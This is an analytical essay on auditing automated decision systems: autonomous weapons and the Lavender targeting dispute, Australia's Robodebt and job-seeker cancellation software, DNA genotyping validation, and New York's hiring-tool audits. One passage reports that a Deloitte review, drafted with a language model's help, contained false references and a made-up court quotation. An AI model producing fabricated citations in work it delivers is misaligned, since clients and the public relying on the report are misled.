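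Their next premise is that a system needs categories to select targets, and a category leaves out most of what is true of a person, including facts that might show she shouldn't be killed. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting bodies, and soldiers treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy. An autonomous weapon sorts people by patterns in data. The person it selects doesn't know which facts put her in the category and has no way to dispute them.

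The psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied mass violence, described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against it. In authorization, someone in authority approves the violence, so others stop asking whether it is right. Routinization divides the work into small tasks, so the question seldom comes up. In dehumanization, perpetrators stop seeing victims as people to whom moral rules apply. Renic and Schwarz expect all three to occur with autonomous weapons, whose operators defer to a computer they don't fully understand and have seconds to act on what it shows them.

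Renic and Schwarz's last premise is that war always leaves some cases unclear, and that a person can hold back in those cases even when the rules allow her to fire. For example, a soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy conscript bathing in a river might decide not to. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would shoot him, and the shot would not fail any legal test. Renic and Schwarz say that rules can cover too many people, which implies that a weapon could pass every legal test and still be indifferent, though they don't say so outright.

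The argument combines a claim about dignity with a prediction. The claim is that it wrongs a person to be killed by a process that can't weigh her moral worth, even if a soldier would have killed her too. No casualty figures could confirm or refute this. The prediction is that restraint will weaken, which its proponents support with historical examples. One of their more recent examples is the American drone programme, which officials first justified as a way to kill confirmed, highest-ranking terrorists. Standards slipped as strikes became routine, and Barack Obama later said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

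These examples are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than about bureaucracies, because people chose the targets in all of them. Renic and Schwarz also selected episodes that went badly and don't compare them with equally systematic forces that showed restraint. They state that they don't equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

### When the standard has the same gap

In a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Schwarz extends the criticism to the philosophers who defend these weapons. She discusses an argument by Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues that only a being with a conscience can suffer trauma from an order to kill, and that armies have a moral duty to minimise such trauma, so they should replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. The argument doesn't mention the person who is killed. A reviewer who used it as a standard would approve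 a weapon because it spares its operators trauma.

Erich Riesen gives a version that is harder to dismiss, arguing that a commander should choose the means that exposes soldiers to the least physical, psychological and moral risk, provided that it doesn't violate justice or make the world worse. Harm to the target can count under that condition, but Schwarz objects that nobody has said how to measure it. Riesen assigns responsibility using tolerance levels, an idea from engineering. On his account, the engineer or regulator is responsible for what the weapon does within set limits, the user is responsible for using it outside them, and nobody is responsible for any remaining unexpected behavior. Schwarz thinks that pairing people with software in this way obscures who is responsible, an effect other researchers have called "agency laundering".

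In a related warning about civilian software, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues argued that fairness is a property of a whole social system, such as a court, and that developers are wrong to treat it as a property of one component. A risk score may have equal error rates for two groups of defendants, but the court still treats the groups unequally if judges follow high scores for one and overrule them for the other. This criticism is more useful to an auditor than Schwarz's because the auditor can act on it by examining the judges as well as the score.

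### The dispute over Lavender

Critics most often cite Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people as suspected fighters. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers to describe how the system was used in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and had marked as many as 37,000 people. Israel's military, the IDF, rejected the main claims in a statement to the Guardian.

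| | Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people and marks targets | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of approved targets |
| Human checks | About 20 seconds per target, mainly to confirm that it was a man | Analysts must independently verify each target |
| Errors | About 10% of those marked | No figure |
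| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior fighter, and over 100 on several occasions for a senior commander | An individual assessment for each target, with no strike if the expected harm is excessive |

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

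The IDF also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of a military AI centre. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage and slides, he described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said his team then chose the threshold. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

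The claim that the army allowed more civilian deaths has better support than the claims about checks and errors. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, which defends the army, accepts that early in the war commanders could approve strikes expected to kill more civilians than before. It argues that critics draw dubious inferences from this and ignore the military situation after Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. The figures of 20 seconds for checks and 10% for errors come only from the officers' accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully check the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

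### What an auditor could have recorded

If the officers told the truth, an auditor with full access at the time could have recorded a breach of the IDF's own rules, which require an independent examination of each target. A 20-second check of a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would miss a man whose brother had given him a militant's old phone.

She could also have found a fault in the label. A source who worked with the data science team said that the training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. The law of war generally treats these workers as civilians, so the label mistranslated a rule, as Colorado's benefits system did. The label also trained the software to rate people who communicate like civil defence workers as likely militants.

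The test that justified relying on Lavender had a similar weakness. The army approved the software for wide use after officers checked several hundred of the people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The figure also applied only to the threshold in use at the time, and one officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose, using invented figures, that the software was right about 90% of the first 20,000 people and 60% of the 17,000 added by lowering the threshold. The list would then contain 8,800 mistakes, or 24%, while officers would still be quoting an error rate of 10%.

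An auditor would have found more to report in the estimates of civilian harm. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* found that the Israeli military often relied on a crude model based mainly on phone use across a whole neighbourhood, and sometimes struck hours after last locating the target. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) likewise concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The auditor could have compared the model's estimates with counts of the people in the buildings.

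An ordinary audit would therefore have found much of what is shocking in the reports, which makes Lavender a weaker example for Renic and Schwarz than it first appears. The auditor would have had more trouble with the numbers that officers chose openly. No treaty specifies what share of targets may be mistakes, and 3,700 people are only about 0.16% of Gaza's civilians, so a defender could truthfully call the false positive rate tiny. The law also doesn't specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable in killing one junior fighter. If officers applied a flat allowance of 20 civilian deaths, the auditor could report that this contradicts the IDF's promise of individual assessments. But if they assessed every strike and stayed below 20, she would have to argue that the deaths were excessive, which she couldn't establish by measuring the software.

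One remark in the reporting, from a senior officer who had used Lavender, closely fits Renic and Schwarz's prediction: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The machine might have had the same effect even with the label, the threshold and the checks corrected.

### The case for machines that follow rules

The same officer also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued similarly in a 2009 book that autonomous weapons might obey the law of war better than people do. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) recounts Arkin's evidence, which includes an American army survey that found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture among soldiers returning from Iraq. A robot wouldn't act from anger or fear, and Arkin thought it needed only to do better than soldiers.

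Renic and Schwarz accept that soldiers have always murdered innocent people in rage. They also cite a finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. They answer that Arkin's machines would remove cruelty that comes from passion and leave the calculated kind. However, people commit calculated cruelty too. According to the officers, people decided to bomb family homes, set the allowance for civilian deaths and lowered the threshold.

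Arkin and his colleagues also designed an "ethical governor", a separate program that stands between a weapon's planning software and its trigger. When the planning software proposes an attack, the governor

1. collects the available evidence about the target and its surroundings;
2. blocks the attack if it would break any prohibition, such as a ban on firing at a cemetery;
3. blocks it unless the orders also require an attack on this kind of target;
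4. searches the available weapons, aiming points and firing positions for the option that will probably destroy the target with the least civilian harm;
5. blocks the attack if even that option exceeds the harm allowed for a target of that importance.

The design addresses part of the sceptics' complaint, because the weapon has to estimate civilian harm and an inspector can read the limit placed on it. But someone still has to choose that limit. An army could enter 20 civilians per junior fighter, and the governor would apply it. Noto La Diega (2018), in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, calls such built-in ethics a marketing ruse. He asks whose values a weapon should apply when a strike on 14 al-Qaeda leaders would kill 600 civilians. The governor can't resolve that question, although a human commander would face it too and might leave no record of how she answered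 it.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further than Arkin and argues that respect for the rule of law requires us to automate it as far as we can. He writes that much of moral and legal life is an attempt to discipline ourselves to rules. An official who scores refugees against a checklist is already a slow part in a machine that policymakers designed. Unlike people in a firefight, programmers can write a weapon's rules at leisure, while colleagues check their work, overseers look for bias and groups with other interests have their say.

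This directly challenges Renic and Schwarz, who want a person to remain free to hold her fire. A soldier with that freedom may use it unfairly, sparing people who remind her of her family and shooting the others. A rule applied by a machine would at least treat both groups alike.

But MacIntosh concedes that understanding the law includes knowing when to break it, so a robot that obeyed blindly would not fully understand it. He also writes that a "fully moral and legal agent must care". As a possible substitute for feeling, he suggests programming a machine to be less likely to pursue a goal the more doing so would frustrate other people's goals. An auditor could inspect the weight such a program gave to other people's interests.

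### Why following the law takes more than rules

Schieman, who teaches at West Point, doubts that a machine could follow the law of war as easily as Arkin and MacIntosh suggest. He argues that laws range from exact instructions to broad principles, that a soldier has to handle them all, and that many depend on a vague word. For example, one article of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air, so how much it demands depends almost entirely on what "reasonable" means.

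The last difficulty is that rules have to be read together. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be carrying the wounded. Commanders allowed this because fighters had used such vehicles to recover weapons, but the attacks undermined the purpose of the protection. A machine that checked only for the emblem would comply with the text but would not detect the conflict.

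Schieman has some sympathy with the reply that a weapon needs only to act lawfully, whether or not it understands the law. But he thinks a weapon trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn a rule that is only nearly right. It could learn that soldiers don't target civilians in ordinary circumstances, when the law says they must never do so. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the difference, because the two rules give different answers only in unusual cases. Language models now interpret vague legal wording much better than the software Schieman had in mind, which weakens that part of his objection. His point about learned rules still holds wherever nobody can inspect what a model has learned.

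Schieman's objection is about competence, while Renic and Schwarz are concerned with indifference to human life. A weapon could apply the word "reasonable" as well as any judge and still be used by an army that accepts 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter.

### Three forms of indifference

"Indifference" can mean a design with no variable for some harm, a design that records the harm but gives it almost no weight, or an institution whose members don't care about it. An audit is much better at finding some of these than others.

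An auditor can look for a missing variable by changing the harm and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a program recommends bombing a building. The auditor runs the case again with 30 more civilians inside and everything else the same. If the program recommends the same strike with the same bomb at the same hour, it is ignoring those civilians. She would have to read the code to learn whether the program has no field for them or a field with a weight of zero. A programmer can change a weight in minutes, but adding a variable requires someone to start collecting the data.

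This test finds only harms that the auditor thinks of. She might vary the number of people in the building and never consider the pump in its basement that supplies a hospital with water. People who would suffer the harm are more likely to think of it, as liver patients did when they asked for quality of life to count. The auditor also has to examine every program in the process. Lavender scored individuals, and separate software estimated how many civilians were in each home. An auditor who examined only Lavender would have reported that families were left out, when the other software did count them, but badly.

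A low weight is easier to measure. Let V be the value a program gives to destroying a target and w the weight it gives to one civilian death. It recommends a strike that would kill n civilians when

V > w × n.

If the auditor adds civilians one at a time and the program first refuses at 21, then w / V lies between 1/21 and 1/20. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths when it attacked low-ranking fighters, which implies that w was at least as large as V. A limit of 20 would mean that w / V, the weight of a civilian's life relative to the value of killing a fighter, had fallen at least twentyfold. The calculation gives only a ratio, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the army had come to value civilians less or a dead fighter more.

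The auditor may have no standard for deciding when a weight is too low, but she can compare the weights one army gives to different people. In another set of trials, she tells the program that the civilians are the army's own citizens. If the limit falls from 20 to zero, the program gives a foreign civilian less than a twentieth of the weight of a citizen. The rule of proportionality protects civilians regardless of nationality, so she could record this as a defect.

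Auditing a program can't reveal an institution's attitude toward using it. Two armies could run the same program with the same limits, one reluctantly and the other without a second thought, and the audit would give the same result for both. An auditor can still look for traces of the attitude in how people work, such as how long officers spend on each target, how often they reject one, and whether anyone investigates mistakes. In an exercise, she could add 100 known civilians to a list of targets and count how many the officers remove. Officers who checked only whether each target was male would remove the women and approve all the men.

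These measures are indirect. An officer who cares may still spend 20 seconds on a target because her commander demands it, while one who cares only about promotion may check every file thoroughly. The people on the target list have more reason to want the second officer reviewing their files. Renic and Schwarz would reply that even a careful office can treat people as items to process. An auditor can't test that claim, because no record of the office's work would count against it. Legislators and voters can still consider it when they decide whether an army should have such weapons.

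Attitudes also affect how the weights change after an audit. By the officers' account, within weeks of 7 October 2023 the army raised its limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter from zero to as many as 20. An audit finished that September could have recorded the old limit correctly without showing how quickly the army would abandon it.

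## Why harmful rules in plain view went unexamined

Writing down a machine's rules makes them easier to examine, but that doesn't ensure anyone will. People who want machines to follow written rules often add that others can then check them. Citron wanted agencies to publish their code for this reason, and MacIntosh expected colleagues and overseers to examine a weapon's rules before anyone used it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments from 2015 to 2019, is a good test of whether people do check. Robodebt's software did what its designers wanted, whereas Colorado's programmers changed the law's meaning while coding it. Robodebt's main rule was unlawful and simple enough to state in a sentence.

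### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits for students and people out of work depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia), which paid them. The tax office held figures for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the software used both. It

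1. took a person's employment income for the year from the tax records;
2. spread it evenly over the year's fortnights;
3. compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits;
4. invited the person to explain any difference;
5. demanded money back if she couldn't show that she had reported correctly.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

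| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | On benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | No |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | Yes |

The software calculates that she hid A$13,000 of earnings. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. By the software's calculation, she was therefore overpaid (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, so the agency demands A$5,850. She actually owes nothing, even though every figure that went into the calculation was correct, including her income for the year.

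Averaging is reliable for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few recipients did. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, uses government data to show that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had stable incomes over a financial year. The share was about 5% for Newstart, the main unemployment payment, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings, with over 80% having periods when their income was more than A$200 a fortnight above or below their average. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year, like the woman in the example. The rule was wrong about nearly everyone with earnings, and an official could have found this by working through one invented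 case.

Officials had a defence of the rule. The software applied averaging only when a person failed to supply better evidence, and compliance officers had long used it as a last resort. Two officials who developed the scheme told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they saw no difference in principle between the old practice and the new one, and the Commission accepted that they honestly believed this. But the officers had usually looked for other information first, for example by contacting employers. The new system skipped that search and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. An inspector who compared the old and new formulas would have found no change, because recipients had been protected by the work officers did before applying the formula.

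### The lawyers and the cabinet

Lawyers examined the rule before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, learned of the proposal in October 2014 and asked for legal advice. In November the lawyers advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Social Services did tell Human Services in January and February 2015 that the law would have to change.

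On 20 February Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a document that mentioned a possible need for new legislation. A month later the proposal went to the cabinet committee that approves spending. It no longer mentioned averaging or any legal difficulty, and it stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. The committee approved it on 25 March.

Part of the explanation is dishonesty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, deliberately misled two Social Services officials by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. The Commission wasn't satisfied that he meant to mislead the cabinet committee, because by then colleagues may have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

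However, the ministers and their advisers could have worked out that something was missing. Human Services had promised savings of about A$1 billion from 866,857 reviews, far more than its staff could do by hand. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reasoned that other departments, particularly Finance, must have understood that only automatic averaging could produce such savings. None of them saw a problem. The proposal was one of 51 from the same portfolio, and the committee worked mainly from summaries in meetings of four to six hours.

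The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission asked whether he had dishonestly avoided an obvious question about the missing warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought a minister working at that pace was unlikely to have noticed the inconsistency, and it found no corrupt conduct. Either way, the committee approved a rule that its papers did not describe.

The later inquiry also blamed a rushed timetable and the "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme. The branch had not properly involved its department's lawyers. The inquiry concluded that, with competent independent advice, the scheme would very likely have gone ahead only with new legislation, if at all.

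### The Ombudsman, the tribunal and the courts

By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, and newspapers were reporting on people who had received false debts. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry and asked Social Services for its legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, intentionally left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. After a second request the department sent it, but said that it concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging, so the scheme no longer needed new legislation. Wilson knew this explanation was misleading. The reply also included new advice from 2017 that supported the scheme. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that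 its author had written it under pressure.

The Ombudsman reported on the scheme in April 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, he determined that it complied with legislation and policy, but according to LSJ's summary of the Royal Commission's findings, he didn't address legality at all. Either way, the government could now cite an independent inquiry when defending the scheme. The Royal Commission blamed both the officials who misled the Ombudsman and weaknesses in his own procedures. He had relied on the departments under investigation to tell him what their lawyers thought, when he could have sought his own legal opinion.

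The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against individual decisions, did better. By the Royal Commission's count, reported in the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal was not satisfied in 431 cases that the debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging. In another 114, it accepted averaging in the circumstances. In one decision, on 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report, it expressly found the method unlawful.

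But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt. Although the tribunal had read the rule correctly, it couldn't cancel the thousands of identical debts that people had never appealed. The departments had no system for noticing that they kept losing on the same point, and they didn't take the question to a higher authority.

A court could do more, and in 2019 Deanna Amato brought a test case in the Federal Court. She had worked full-time for half a financial year and then received a student payment for the other half, almost exactly the pattern in the example above. Her case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation, and the scheme stopped soon afterwards. At the end of 2020 the government settled a class action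 covering about 430,000 debts. It refunded more than A$720 million and paid A$112 million in compensation.

The Solicitor-General's advice came nearly five years after the first legal advice. The delay mattered because about four-fifths of the scheme's reviews came after the press, the Ombudsman and the tribunal had all begun to ask questions. Human Services carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in later phases, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

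Dishonesty probably explains only part of this failure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, although it lacked the admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. It cleared the other four people of corruption but agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how officials had run the scheme. In a 2021 judgment on the class action, Justice Murphy wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that little in the material proved they knew the scheme was unlawful. If most people who saw the rule were honest, punishing dishonesty would not have been enough to stop it.

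### The state of the reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes to most of these checks. It said every new budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on this, and state whether the government's central legal office agrees. It also said departments should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman, and the tribunal should publish important decisions. Finally, it asked the government to consider creating a legal framework for automated decisions, with business rules open to independent experts, and giving a body the power to audit such systems.

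In November 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. In February 2026 officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had carried out the recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals and on the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. The Commission's account of what they said doesn't cover the proposed law or the audit body. When the Commission's findings came out in March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

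The budget rules are an improvement because they would have put the November 2014 advice in front of ministers. But lawyers can assess only what a proposal describes, and the proposal that reached cabinet in 2015 left out averaging. If an official had asked the central legal office to review that text, the office might have found nothing wrong. Lawyers also need to see the calculation itself, preferably with a few worked cases, such as a person who was employed for half the year.

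These rules also apply to new proposals. An existing system can become unlawful when Parliament changes the law around it, as happened with Australia's automated penalties for job seekers.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Job seekers under the Targeted Compliance Framework collect demerits when they miss appointments or other tasks without a valid reason. Someone with five demerits in six months enters what officials call the penalty zone if two reviews have found them capable of doing the tasks. The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the payment stops, and the person must reapply and wait four weeks.

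In April 2022, Parliament made this last step discretionary by changing "must" to "may", but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. First Nations people were 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness.

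The amendment changed a single word in a published statute, and officials noticed the change before it became law. In April 2021 staff at Services Australia, which makes the payments, read a draft and asked what removing "must" would mean. They told DEWR, the employment department, that it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR answered that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of further concerns. Within DEWR, the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment would do, and neither team asked the other.

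Later quality checks couldn't have filled this gap, because DEWR's reviews looked mainly at individual decisions and its software tests relied on business rules that already assumed automatic cancellation was lawful.

Outside lawyers found the error in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter, two months after the Royal Commission's report, when the department had good reason to act quickly. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had left job seekers to bear the risk of the delay. In September 2024 the department paused a second type of cancellation, but errors in its internal processes caused another 45 people to lose their payments anyway.

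Robodebt even delayed one of the safeguards. The 2022 amendments required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on natural justice, bias and transparency in online employment services. DEWR drafted one, but postponed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission's report to keep it consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. In August 2025, more than three years after Parliament required the framework, DEWR still hadn't issued it.

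By 1 December 2025 the agencies had paid 604 people A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman called the process unfair because people who wanted to claim further losses had to find old records to prove the effects of the government's mistake. In his report, he also noted concerns about the second type of cancellation and cited a Guardian story about an analysis that put the number of people affected above 300,000.

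### Deloitte's assurance review

DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the whole system. Deloitte could study the code, the business rules and internal documents, and interview the staff. Outside critics of automated decisions usually lack this access.

Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) found that the business rules did not accurately represent the statute and could not be traced to the legal tests they were supposed to apply. Programmers had bypassed the rules engine with hard-coded fixes, which left thousands of lines of duplicated or conflicting code. They also had no map linking the parts of the system. Deloitte found no sign that the software had ever given officials a way to exercise discretion. It could not provide assurance about the system's decisions, the business rules behind them or the department's oversight.

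The review also re-examined three incidents, affecting at least 1,326 people, that DEWR had described as IT defects. In two of them the code worked as designed, so an ordinary software test would have missed the fault, which lay in how the designers had turned policy into logic in 2018. Deloitte wrote that this finding raised its confidence in the system's technical stability but lowered its confidence in the rules.

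Deloitte's own report contained errors that its checks had missed. On 3 October 2025, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a corrected version that removed more than a dozen of them, according to Region, a Canberra news site. The errors included false references and, according to the news summary *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*, a made-up quotation attributed to the Federal Court. Deloitte had used a language model to help produce the report. In a letter to DEWR's secretary on 14 October, Deloitte apologised and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. DEWR confirmed that the firm would repay the last instalment of its fee, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page records more corrections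 in February 2026.

Deloitte says that the corrections to its statement did not affect its findings. The finding about discretion is safe because the Ombudsman separately reached the same conclusion. It is harder for readers to check the finding about tracing rules to law, since the statement supports it with internal documents identified only by number.

Even a flawless review would not have settled whether the rules were lawful. DEWR hadn't engaged Deloitte to give legal advice, and the statement expressly excludes any assessment of whether individual decisions were valid. Deloitte could still report that nobody had shown the rules to be lawful.

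### Giving someone the duty to ask

More access would have helped outsiders. Whiteford wrote about averaging in 2017, but at the time he thought the agency couldn't have done anything so crude. If Human Services had published the rule in 2015, he and others could have worked through an example and objected before the first letters went out.

People inside government, though, had the access they needed. The lawyers at Social Services understood averaging in 2014, and DEWR owned both the software and the policy behind the cancellations. But in each case, no one had both the duty to ask whether the rule was lawful and the power to stop it if it wasn't. The lawyers could answer the question but couldn't block the scheme. The tribunal could overturn only individual debts. The Ombudsman could investigate the whole system but only make recommendations, and he depended on the officials he was investigating.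 The Federal Court had the power to stop the scheme, but it had to wait for someone to sue.

Such a reviewer would need some independence from the people who want the savings, and the right to see the calculation as well as the proposal. She would also have to repeat the review whenever the law or the software changed. The audit body that the Royal Commission suggested could do this if Parliament gave it the power to suspend a rule. If it could only report, it would be in much the same position as the Ombudsman in 2017.

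A few years without a scandal would be weak evidence that the reforms work, because Robodebt ran for years before the government admitted it was unlawful. A public count of the proposals that legal reviewers stopped or changed before launch would be better evidence. If they never stopped or changed any, the review would probably be a formality. The government could also publish the time between the first written doubt about a rule and the decision to suspend it. This took almost five years for Robodebt and nearly ten months for the job seekers' cancellations.

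An outside lawyer could test the system more directly by picking fifty rules at random from benefits software in use and asking the agency to show which provision authorises each one. She could also plant an unlawful rule in a practice proposal, as Vohra and Ravikiran planted known disparities in their hiring data, and see whether the reviewers found it. Income averaging would be a fair rule to try first.

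## What a passed audit does and does not certify

Some governments already require the kind of check that Robodebt never had. New York City makes employers audit certain hiring software every year, and American forensic laboratories must test DNA software before they use it in criminal cases. Supporters expect these requirements to expose embedded values and bad rules. Critics warn of "audit washing", in which a weak audit lends credibility to a system whose faults remain.

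What a passed audit certifies depends largely on its standard, its scope (how much of the process the auditor examines) and the auditor's access. Deloitte, which had wide access to Australia's job-seeker system, declined to give assurance. Most auditors get less access, and a pass from them is no evidence about anything outside the limits of their audit.

### A DNA standard that was easy to meet

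A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates whether a particular person was one of them. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed divided by their probability if an unknown person contributed instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the results are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 means they are more probable if an unknown person did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

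Each laboratory must test the software itself before using it in casework. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a standard for these tests, ASB 018. The tests are meant to show which kinds of sample the software can handle and when the laboratory should not rely on it. Federal judges have excluded results when a sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

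In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests that meet the standard also achieve its purpose. They found five public test reports, all on STRmix, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. They listed every "shall" requirement the standard places on laboratories, read each as generously as its wording allowed, and looked for a passage in each report that would satisfy it. All five reports complied on this reading. The researchers then worked out the standard's goals from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and compared the reports with those goals.

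None of the five reports used the errors found in testing to decide which kinds of sample the laboratory should refuse to analyse. One report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked as many as 13 in every 1,000 non-contributors to a sample and missed as many as 16% of real contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected, though it had never stated what error rates it would accept. In doing so, it made an unwritten value judgement that such rates are tolerable in a criminal trial.

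The Florida and Maryland laboratories also left the hardest part of the analyst's job out of their tests. The analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong number can change the result. Both laboratories entered the true number, so their tests couldn't reveal errors caused by a wrong estimate. One of New York's reports used analysts' own estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and in several of those cases the software missed a real contributor.

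The standard's wording allows all of this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, and perform "sufficient" studies, without specifying how many. Maryland used one four-person sample to check whether repeated runs gave consistent results, while New York used eight samples with two to five contributors. The standard also requires test samples to represent the laboratory's intended casework, but it doesn't require the laboratory to specify that casework, so nobody can check whether the samples represent it.

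The study is better evidence of what the standard permits than of its effects. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five reports predate it. The researchers expect there are around a hundred such reports, and a real assessor might read the requirements more strictly than they did. Two of the researchers also testify regularly as experts in cases involving this software. Still, laboratories that could meet a new standard with their old tests had little reason to improve them. They also benefited in court, where the judge in *U.S. v. Anderson* counted the software's compliance with this standard and another as a reason to admit the evidence.

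### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by race and sex, to publish a summary, and to tell applicants about the tools. The auditor reports impact ratios for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although a rejected applicant might use the figure to sue under other laws.

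The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. It can also miss a disparity in who gets an interview. If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only those with much higher scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published audit would give an impact ratio of 0.48 / 0.52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.04 / 0.16, or 0.25, but the published audit would not include that figure.

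According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the city's rules also leave much to the auditor, including how she gets access to the software, what evidence she collects and how she interprets it.

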